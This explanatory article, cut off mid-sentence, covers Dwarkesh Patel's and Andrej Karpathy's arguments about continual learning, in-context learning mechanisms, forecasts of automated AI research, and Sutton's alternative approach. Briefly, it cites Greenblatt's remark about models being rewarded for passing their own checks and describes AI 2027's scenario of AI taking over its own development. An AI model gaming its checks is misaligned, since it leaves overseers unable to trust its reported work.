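# Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy on continual learning as the bottleneck to AGI

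## How language models learn, in training and within a session

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later ran AI at Tesla. In June 2025 Patel argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do essentially any intellectual job a person can, was not imminent, because language models do not get better with practice on the job as people do. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AI agents able to work like an employee or an intern would take about a decade. He said current agents lack several things, including continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after a model's release, without the loss of earlier skills.

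Both arguments depend on where a language model stores what it learns. It can store information in its weights, which persist across sessions, or in its context, which lasts only for the current session.

### Weights and context

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine which token it predicts next. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets most of their values. The model predicts the next token of some passage, and the training software scores how wrong the prediction was (the loss). The software then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would have made the loss smaller (the gradient), and nudges every weight that way. This procedure is gradient descent:

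new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Meta's Llama Team trained its models this way on about 15 trillion tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

Later training also changes the weights by gradient descent, but uses different material. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, often good answers for the network to imitate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes many attempts at a task whose result a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely.

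A language model uses the same weights for all its skills, so an update that helps with new material can damage old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is one reason developers normally train a model, release it, and then leave its weights unchanged.

The other place is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a network design built around an operation called attention. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token in the window: a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content. When the model processes a new token, it also computes a query, a third list that it compares with all the earlier keys. It then blends the values in proportion to how well their keys match the query. The model stores old keys and values in the KV cache so that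 it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

A language model given a few solved examples of an unfamiliar task will often do the next one correctly. This is called in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines it as learning in which the weights stay fixed and only the model's internal activity changes as it processes the prompt. That activity disappears when the session ends, so the next session starts with an empty context window and the same weights.

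### Patel's comparison, using Llama 3

Patel told Karpathy that models seem most intelligent within a session, for instance when one backtracks to correct its own mistake. This is puzzling if nearly all the learning happens in pretraining. Patel tentatively offered an explanation based on a calculation about the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. His 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the same calculation in a footnote.

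The model's 70 billion weights take up 16 bits each, for a total of 1.12 trillion bits. That is about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training data.

The cache figure follows from the design that the Llama Team published. The model has 80 layers, each layer keeps 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. That makes 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 numbers per token, or about 320 kilobytes at two bytes each. This is about 2.6 million bits per token, roughly 35 million times the figure for the weights.

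Karpathy more or less agreed and explained it in terms of memory. A model's weights hold a "hazy recollection" of its training data, because training compresses trillions of tokens into a far smaller network. The context window is more like working memory, where the model can access every token directly. Karpathy said that a model asked about a book will give a roughly right answer, and a much better one if the user pastes in the chapter first.

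The memory analogy holds up better than the number does. Patel's ratio compares amounts of storage, and storage is a poor guide to how much anything has learned. Running the same sum for all three sizes of Llama 3, at 15 trillion training tokens each, makes the problem visible:

| Model | Weight storage per training token | Cache per context token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0085 bits | 128 KB | about 120 million |
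| Llama 3 70B | 0.075 bits | 320 KB | about 35 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 0.43 bits | 504 KB | about 10 million |

Patel's ratio is a poor measure of how much better a model learns in context than in training. By that measure, the smallest model would have the biggest advantage, but the Llama Team saw signs of the reverse. Extra training on mathematics problems raised the 8B model's score on a standard test by 24 percent and did almost nothing for the 405B model, which the team attributed to the larger model's strong in-context learning. The ratio also depends on the size of the cache, which is partly an engineering choice. The 70B model has 64 attention heads (units that each run their own query), but they share only 8 sets of keys and values to keep the cache small. If Meta had given each head its own set, the ratio would have been eight times as high, about 280 million, but that wouldn't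 mean the model was eight times better at learning.

Each token gives Llama 3 at most 17 bits of information, because the model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and 17 bits can distinguish 131,072. The usual amount is lower because real text is predictable. Yet each token adds 2.6 million bits to the cache. Anyone who has the text and the weights can rebuild the cache exactly, so almost all of it must re-express what the weights already encode, computed for each token at its place in the text.

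The estimate for the weights is also too high, because a 16-bit weight stores less than 16 bits of learned information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models with up to 1.5 billion weights and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits across several studies. If the 3.6 figure can be extrapolated to 70 billion weights, Llama 3 70B keeps about 0.017 bits per training token. A token in context holds at most 17 bits, so the ratio between the two falls from 35 million to about a thousand.

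Even a thousandfold gap would be large, but counting bits can also understate what a model learns in a session. A model that works out why a program crashes has found the bug, even though by this count it has added no information beyond what its weights and the text already implied.

A fairer test gives a model the same examples in context and through fine-tuning, then compares the scores. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, ran this test on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, using four text-classification tasks and up to eight solved examples. The model scored higher with the examples in context in most settings. When the task was sorting news stories by topic, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy. Fine-tuning took 512 examples to reach 69%, about what the model achieved with a handful in context. The model is old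 and the fine-tuning method was basic, so the exact size of the gap is not very informative. But the result supports Patel's hunch, because a few examples helped the model much more in context than through fine-tuning.

At 320 kilobytes per token, a full window of 128,000 tokens needs a cache of about 42 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model's weights. At around 430,000 tokens, the cache would be larger than the weights. A central complaint in Patel's essay is that a store that grows with every token cannot hold a career's worth of experience.

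Engineers can discard much of the cache with little loss of accuracy, but how much depends on what the model must do with the text afterwards. With the compaction method in *ARC-KV* (2026), the 8B Llama model kept 5 to 20% of its cache and scored 64 to 66% on reading-comprehension questions about long articles, against 64% with the full cache. On RULER, a separate test of long-context skills, it retained 98.6% of its full-cache score with a fifth of the cache. *The KV-Surgeon* (2026) reports that a twentyfold cut lowered a Google model's reading-comprehension score only from 70.6% to 70.0%, but lowered its score on another benchmark from 74.5% to 63.0%.

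### Does in-context learning run gradient descent?

Patel's calculation came out of a disagreement with Karpathy about in-context learning. Patel had said that gradient descent during pretraining gives a model the ability to learn in context, much as evolution gave people the ability to learn in a lifetime, but that in-context learning is a different process. Karpathy was not so sure. He called in-context learning pattern completion within the context window, then recalled a paper in which researchers trained a network to do linear regression from examples in its context. They found something like gradient descent in its layers, and also set a network's weights by hand to perform it. Karpathy guessed that in-context learning is "probably doing a bit of some funky gradient descent internally", though he added that nobody really knows.

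He did not name the paper. The closest match is *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues. Its central idea needs only a little algebra. Linear regression means finding the W in y = Wx from pairs of x and y. Start with W = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error over N examples. The prediction for a new x is then

prediction = (η / N) × sum over the examples of yᵢ × (xᵢ · x_new)

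Each example's answer is weighted in proportion to how well its x lines up with the new one. Attention computes the same sort of sum, with each value weighted by the match between its key and the query. If the keys are the x's, the values are the y's and the query is the new x, a single attention layer performs one step of gradient descent without changing any of the network's weights. For example, given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and η = 0.4, the sum is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct.

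That proves a Transformer could work this way. To see whether training would find the same solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer network on a stream of random regression problems, and its weights matched the hand-built ones after a simple rescaling. It also made the same kind of errors as gradient descent on inputs outside its training range. They had to simplify the network by leaving out softmax, the step in standard attention that turns match scores into proportions. Trained networks with more layers beat plain gradient descent given one step per layer, and behaved like a variant that corrects for the curvature of the loss. The researchers limited their findings to small Transformers and simple regression.

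Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), working on the same toy problem in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, also showed that a Transformer can implement gradient descent. But gradient descent was the closest match only for the single-layer networks they trained, and even there the fit was loose. Networks of two to four layers came closer to ridge regression, a method that favours small weights, and those of eight or more matched the exact least-squares answer.

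*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares a transformer's successive layers with successive steps of known algorithms. The layers best matched an iterative form of Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope and needs exponentially fewer steps than gradient descent. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps. The gradient descent and Newton explanations are closer than they sound, since Fu and colleagues note later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method.

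All of these networks were trained only on regression problems, whereas a language model picks up in-context learning as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. Shen and colleagues raised this objection and tested it on LLaMA-7B. The hand-built solution needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but LLaMA's matrices had far fewer zeros. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order has no effect, but shuffling the examples in a prompt changed LLaMA's predictions. It changed them more than it changed the results of training methods that take examples one at a time. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was still an open hypothesis for real language models.

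The mechanism of in-context learning is still unsettled, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, lists it as an open question. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, draw a parallel with reinforcement learning for prompts that contain scored attempts, though it is exact only under simplifying conditions. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives a different account, in which a model either recognises a task it met in training or, if its training was varied enough, extrapolates to a new one. Karpathy was about right to call an internal optimiser "possible", since there is good evidence that something like one runs inside the layers of small networks doing regression, but nobody has shown it for the models people use.

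A later result links context to weights more closely than Karpathy's guess did. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that for most current designs, a small, exactly computable patch to the weights can replace the whole effect of a prompt. When they removed the prompt from Google's Gemma 3 and patched the weights instead, the model produced the same token at every step, at high numerical precision. They note that this does not show the model runs such a learning procedure itself. Each patch also works for only one token, and the next token needs a new patch computed from the full context. The patches therefore don't combine what the model picked up in a session into a single change to the weights that could be saved.

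## Patel's argument that AI cannot yet learn on the job

Patel's argument began with his own experience of using language models. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, posted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site on 2 June 2025, he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce the show. He wanted models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips to post on Twitter, and write essays with him a passage at a time. Language models should be good at these tasks, which are short and take text and produce text, but Patel scored the models "5/10".

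Patel thought 5/10 was impressive, but it bothered him that the score never rose. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what the audience likes and what excites him. With a model, he could only keep rewriting the prompt, which produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in his staff.

Patel argued that users can teach a language model only through written notes, and he compared this to teaching the saxophone the same way. A child normally learns to play by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. In Patel's analogy, each student instead gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Patel thought that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however refined the notes became.

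Patel did see models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended.

One remedy is to carry a summary forward. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a command called /compact that condenses a long session into a short text. Patel found that the agent would often undo a hard-won optimization afterward because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even worse outside software, where more of the skill is hard to put into words.

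Developers could also train a model for each job by reinforcement learning, but Patel objected that his editors got good without anyone building a practice environment for every part of their work. He could imagine a smarter model that turned a little feedback into practice problems and trained itself on them, but he thought this would be very hard to build and didn't know how widely the results would carry over.

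### What Patel forecast in June 2025

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Patel's podcast that AI would automate white-collar work within about five years even if progress in AI stalled, because companies could easily collect data on each job. Patel disagreed, writing that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. He argued that models would do many subtasks passably but couldn't build up the context an employee needs.

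He also named two dates at which he would take an even bet. The first was 2028, for an AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week. That includes finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He had several reasons for not expecting it sooner. An agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which slows training. Models also lack an internet-sized dataset of people using computers. Even simple-looking ideas take time to develop, as with the two years between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length.

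The second date was 2032, for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Patel's test was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his channel as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to current models, but GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

Patel was much more optimistic about what would follow once AI could learn on the job. Copies of a model could merge what each had learned, which people cannot do. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once, and Patel thought it might quickly become a superintelligence even without further improvements to its algorithms. He expected some warning, because companies would rush to release a half-working version first.

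### The macrophage and the case against training skills in advance

By the end of 2025, AI companies were paying for many practice environments in which models learned to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argued that this made no sense if AGI was close, because AGI would require models that learn on the job, and training such models in these skills in advance would be pointless.

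He illustrated this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do this. Patel thought this missed why people are worth hiring. Each lab prepares its slides in its own way, and he argued that nobody will pay for a training pipeline for one lab's macrophages and then another for its next small task. He accepted that it's efficient to train a model once to use common tools like browsers, but he thought most jobs depend on company-specific skills that change from day to day.

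The dilemma about training in advance is a weaker argument than the macrophage example. A company can teach its models Excel because customers will pay for that now, whatever it expects them to do in three years, so its spending on that training is poor evidence about how far off human-like learning is. The macrophage example doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because each new task requires another custom pipeline.

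In the same essay, Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually, much as in-context learning has kept improving since GPT-3 made it famous in 2020. He guessed that a company would release a first version in 2026, and that reaching the human level could take another 5 to 10 years. He expected rivals to copy the first version within months. He also expected diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work and the next thousand less. He therefore no longer expected whichever company solved the problem first to pull far ahead of its rivals, though he still thought that AIs able to pool their learning would matter far more than most people imagined.

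### Replies from Mowshowitz, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to the June essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He called much of Patel's trouble a "Skill Issue", meaning that the user was at fault. He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of them and load it at the start of every session. He also suggested putting the reason for an optimization in a code comment, which the agent would see before changing anything, although he didn't know whether this worked yet. He added that people are expensive to train, and that some employees cost more than they bring in for years.

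Mowshowitz is probably right about writing style. Shen and colleagues' test on LLaMA-7B also suggests that a few examples in context can help a lot. The lost optimization is harder to fix, because somebody has to work out which reasons will matter later, which a good employee does without being told. Mowshowitz also said that, with enough effort, he could program a robot to play the saxophone essentially perfectly. That may be true, but it would require an engineer for every task, which is the expense Patel was complaining about.

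Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay and also had a median estimate of about 2032 for when AI would transform the world. But in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, he rejected the idea that reinforcement learning is different in kind from how people learn at work. He argued that people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what a reinforcement learning update does. AIs do this less well because they can't judge their own work reliably, especially once training rewards them for passing their own checks, and because they learn less from each attempt (poor sample efficiency). Greenblatt thought both gaps were differences of degree and were shrinking.

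An AI that can learn from corrections can still be unfit for a job if it needs far more of them than a person would. An editor who needed a thousand corrections to learn one preference would be no use to Patel, even if they eventually learned it.

Greenblatt's second objection, which has held up well, was that for most useful tasks the main limit was something other than learning on the job. In mid-2025, AI agents could not match a software engineer given three hours, usually because they were poor at acting independently or got confused. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents made that progress without the human-like learning that Patel still finds missing.

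Greenblatt also roughly estimated how capable an AI with human-level sample efficiency would be. He put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as much as a top human from the same amount of data and computation would therefore almost immediately be far beyond any person. He expected companies to automate AI research before they reached human-level sample efficiency, by making up for inefficient learning with more data and practice.

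Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, went further. In a comment that Mowshowitz's post confirms he wrote, he said his only serious disagreement with Patel was over continual learning, which he gave a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to outperform human programmers by early 2028 and research to then speed up so much that an idea otherwise due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In it, a crude version of continual learning comes first, with developers fine-tuning the model every week, and eventually every day, on new data that includes its real work.

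Patel dismissed this idea in December 2025. He called it the plan to build an "automated Ilya", after OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and compared it to a shop that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's basic ability to learn would find the algorithm behind AGI, which people have searched for for most of a century.

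### Patel's change of mind in November 2026

Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected superintelligence, which he defined as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, to follow by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier that year, his estimate would have been at least most of a decade.

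Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel most. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel accepted that AI had done best where answers are easy to check and that it showed little sign of asking deep new questions, but it had solved the problem without that ability.

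He then argued that AI research suits this kind of ability better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof is often only a means to it. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and they can test that by experiment. He gave the Transformer as an example. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing published ideas. Persistence and wide knowledge might have been enough to invent it.

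Patel stood by his complaint about current models in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor", and that AIs remain worse than people at almost everything. The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for an employee, though a model can fall short for reasons other than an inability to learn.

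Patel now expects AI to overcome this weakness by a different route. He thinks an AI only has to be good at improving numbers that a computer can check to discover how to build an AI that learns like a person. He previously thought it would have to learn that way itself first.

Cindy Wu, a critic on X, objected that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replied with a list that included the pretraining loss on text the model has not seen, how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

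The video game measure matters most for Patel's original argument because it measures the ability he says is missing. If AI researchers can raise that score, they are working directly on the bottleneck. But mastering a game is much easier to score than learning a job. Patel's 2025 test, whether an editor understands the channel after six months, takes six months to run, and a person has to judge the result. A research team, human or automated, would need a faster substitute, and Wu's objection would apply to any substitute it chose.

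Wu also said Patel had not addressed the problem of getting the data. Patel answered with a study he had funded, in which Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared pretraining datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field, so Patel expects AI to automate it too. It's less clear that filtering would help with the macrophage problem, where the useful information exists only in one lab.

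### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Patel's best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

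The public part of the case relies on an index that combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that the models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

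Patel's forecast needs much more than a doubling. He expects automated research to fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one. That is six times the old pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster researchers must already be working in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Her reasoning starts from the fact that progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software:

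overall pace = (1 − s) + s × m

Here s is the share of earlier progress that came from software, and m is how many times faster software now improves. If s is between a half and two-thirds, m must be 2.5 to 3 to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. If the computing power researchers need to test their ideas matters as much as their labour, m grows only with the square root of labour, so they must work 4 to 9 times as fast to reach that range. She puts the current figure at perhaps 10, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

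For six times the old pace, the same equation gives an m of 8.5 to 11 and a labour speed-up of roughly 70 to 120 times, assuming that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Cotra thinks the gains could compound quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But on her own model, the doubling that METR measured is still far from the year that Patel describes.

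OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. People at OpenAI still choose which ideas to pursue.

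Epoch AI tested whether an AI can invent a new training method, which is closer to what Patel needs. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave models thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to work on a problem that human researchers had recently solved in a paper the models had never seen. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes, so the agents failed to find the kind of technique that on-the-job learning might require.

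Epoch's result comes from one problem, and companies have released stronger models since. It is also compatible with METR's, because agents can double the pace of research by running experiments and writing code while people supply the ideas. That doubling is encouraging for Patel if solving continual learning mostly takes engineering and better data, but Epoch's result is more relevant if it takes a new idea on the scale of the Transformer.

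Forecasters disagree widely, and this evidence doesn't settle who is right. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts the chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a little under 30%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation that Patel hosted, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI researchers could get years of progress out of a fixed stock of computing power and real-world data.

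Kokotajlo, in the same conversation, put the chance above 50%. He expects weaknesses such as inefficient learning from data to "melt away" once AI research is fully automated. Patel's new forecast depends on much the same step, and the evidence for it is so far indirect. METR measured faster progress on tasks that people had already specified well, while the work Patel wants from an editor is hard to specify.

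## Karpathy on ghosts, reinforcement learning and a decade of agents

Karpathy agreed with Patel that models lack continual learning, but he saw it as one missing part of a system worth building on. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, thinks the system starts in the wrong place. Sutton appeared on Patel's podcast a few weeks before Karpathy did, and Karpathy's idea that AI companies are building "ghosts" began as a reply to him.

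### Sutton's case against starting from human text

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton argued that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. An agent that learns from experience acts, sees the consequences and adjusts, but a language model makes no lasting adjustment when a user's reply is unexpected. Sutton also thought that a model trained to predict text has no real goal, so nothing makes one answer better than another.

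Patel replied that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems does give a model a goal. Sutton accepted this but thought mathematics was a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn from experience what its actions do in the world.

Sutton's explanation of why people have to learn at work is close to Patel's macrophage example. Under the "big world hypothesis" that he and his former student Khurram Javed propose, the world is so large that nobody can teach an agent in advance everything it will need to know. A new employee, for example, has to learn about particular clients and their tastes on the job. Sutton wants an agent to learn all of this directly in its weights, with no separate training phase.

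Patel asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for such an agent. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake, but said it has always turned out to be one in practice. He guessed that researchers get locked into the approach. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods able to use more computing power keep overtaking methods built on human knowledge. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go partly from human games, but its successor AlphaZero used none and became stronger.

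### The zebra and "crappy evolution"

Karpathy replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He doubted that AlphaZero proves much about the wider world, because Go is a simple, closed environment. He also doubted that animals learn from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes because evolution has already set up most of what its brain needs. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program would.

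AI companies can't rerun evolution, but they can train on the internet. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it gives a network a workable starting point, which reinforcement learning can then improve. The result is a "ghost", an imitation of people distilled from the documents they have written. He suggested that ghosts might be to animals what planes are to birds, and thought researchers could make ghosts more like animals over time. He also agreed with Sutton that human choices shape every stage of a language model's training, and said he had "double digit percent uncertainty" about his own position.

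Karpathy had first-hand evidence that an agent's starting point matters. In OpenAI's early years he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, a project he told Patel was far too early. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Companies now build such agents on top of language models.

Patel objected that pretraining supplies knowledge directly, whereas evolution supplies the ability to learn. He put human DNA at three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so he argued that evolution must have found a compact learning algorithm that each person uses to acquire knowledge.

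A zebra foal can run almost from birth, which counts against the strong form of this objection. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, also argued that evolution provides a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in very few bits. But Patel's distinction works well for the jobs he cares about, such as podcast editing, which everyone has to learn.

### The cognitive core

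Karpathy called Patel's objection fair and answered that pretraining does two separate things. It fills the network with knowledge and builds internal circuits for skills such as in-context learning. On this view, pretraining does find a learning algorithm, as evolution did, but the model loses what it learns this way when the session ends.

Karpathy thought models' knowledge might be a handicap, because they rely on what they have memorized when they should be working something out. He wanted researchers to remove most of it and keep a "cognitive core", a model that can reason, plan and experiment but looks up facts when it needs them. He guessed that a billion weights might be enough, compared with around a trillion in the largest models of the time. He thought people benefit from being bad at memorizing, because it forces them to look for general patterns.

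Mowshowitz expects the idea to fail. He accepts that a smaller model is cheaper to run, but thinks broad knowledge is part of thinking well. He argues that someone with the same raw intelligence but much less knowledge would be "kind of dumb" in practice.

A cognitive core would also do little to solve Patel's problem by itself. A model that remembers less has to read more before it can start work, and everything it reads takes up space in the context window. An editor built this way would have to reread the history of Patel's channel in every session, unless it could also store what it learned on the job.

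### Sutton's company and the claim about forgetting

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. According to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying old data. The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

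A network trained only on new data tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers who want to add a lot of new material therefore usually train a fresh network on the old and new data together, which is very expensive for a large language model. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop.

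The main published evidence for continual backprop concerns a different problem. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks gradually lose the ability to learn new things. The researchers trained an image network on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did no better than a simple linear model.

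Continual backprop is ordinary training, except that at each step the software resets a tiny share of the network's least-used units to random starting values, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with. The network kept learning new image tasks for as long as the researchers ran it. A simpler method that penalizes large weights also worked on the image tasks, but continual backprop gave better results with a simulated ant that had to relearn how to walk whenever the floor became more or less slippery.

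These experiments don't show whether the network still recognised cats and houses after 2,000 tasks, because the researchers tested it on each pair of classes only right after training on that pair. In another experiment, they added new image classes while continuing to train on the old ones, to study plasticity separately from forgetting. Continual backprop might make forgetting worse in some cases, since a rarely used unit could hold a skill that an agent needs only once a year.

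The "ideas behind" continual backprop may do more to prevent forgetting than the algorithm itself. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes an agent that learns a separate learning rate for each weight. In principle, it could protect an old skill by lowering the rates of the weights that skill depends on. But *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), a set of notes on his plans, lists forgetting in deep networks as a problem with no reliable solution. Sutton may be right that forgetting is curable, but continual backprop has not yet been shown to cure it in a language model.

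Patel took a position between the two men's. On a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were still a good way to get civilization started.

### "Sucking supervision through a straw"

Karpathy defended reinforcement learning as a stage of training but criticized how it works. He told Patel that it is "terrible", but that the imitation methods before it were much worse. In his example, a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three of them reach the right answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns.

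The size of the push depends on the method. A common form of RLVR gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 and compares it with the rest of its group:

multiplier = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The group average is 0.03, and the standard deviation is √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.1706. A correct attempt therefore gets a multiplier of 0.97 / 0.1706 = +5.69, and a failed one gets −0.03 / 0.1706 = −0.18. The software applies the same multiplier to every token in the attempt, so training makes a 2,000-token dead end more likely if it was part of a correct attempt, and discourages all of a failed attempt even if only the last line was wrong.

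Karpathy described this as "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute or more of work yields a single number. Information theory gives a limit on how much that number can convey. When 3% of attempts succeed, one pass-or-fail result carries on average

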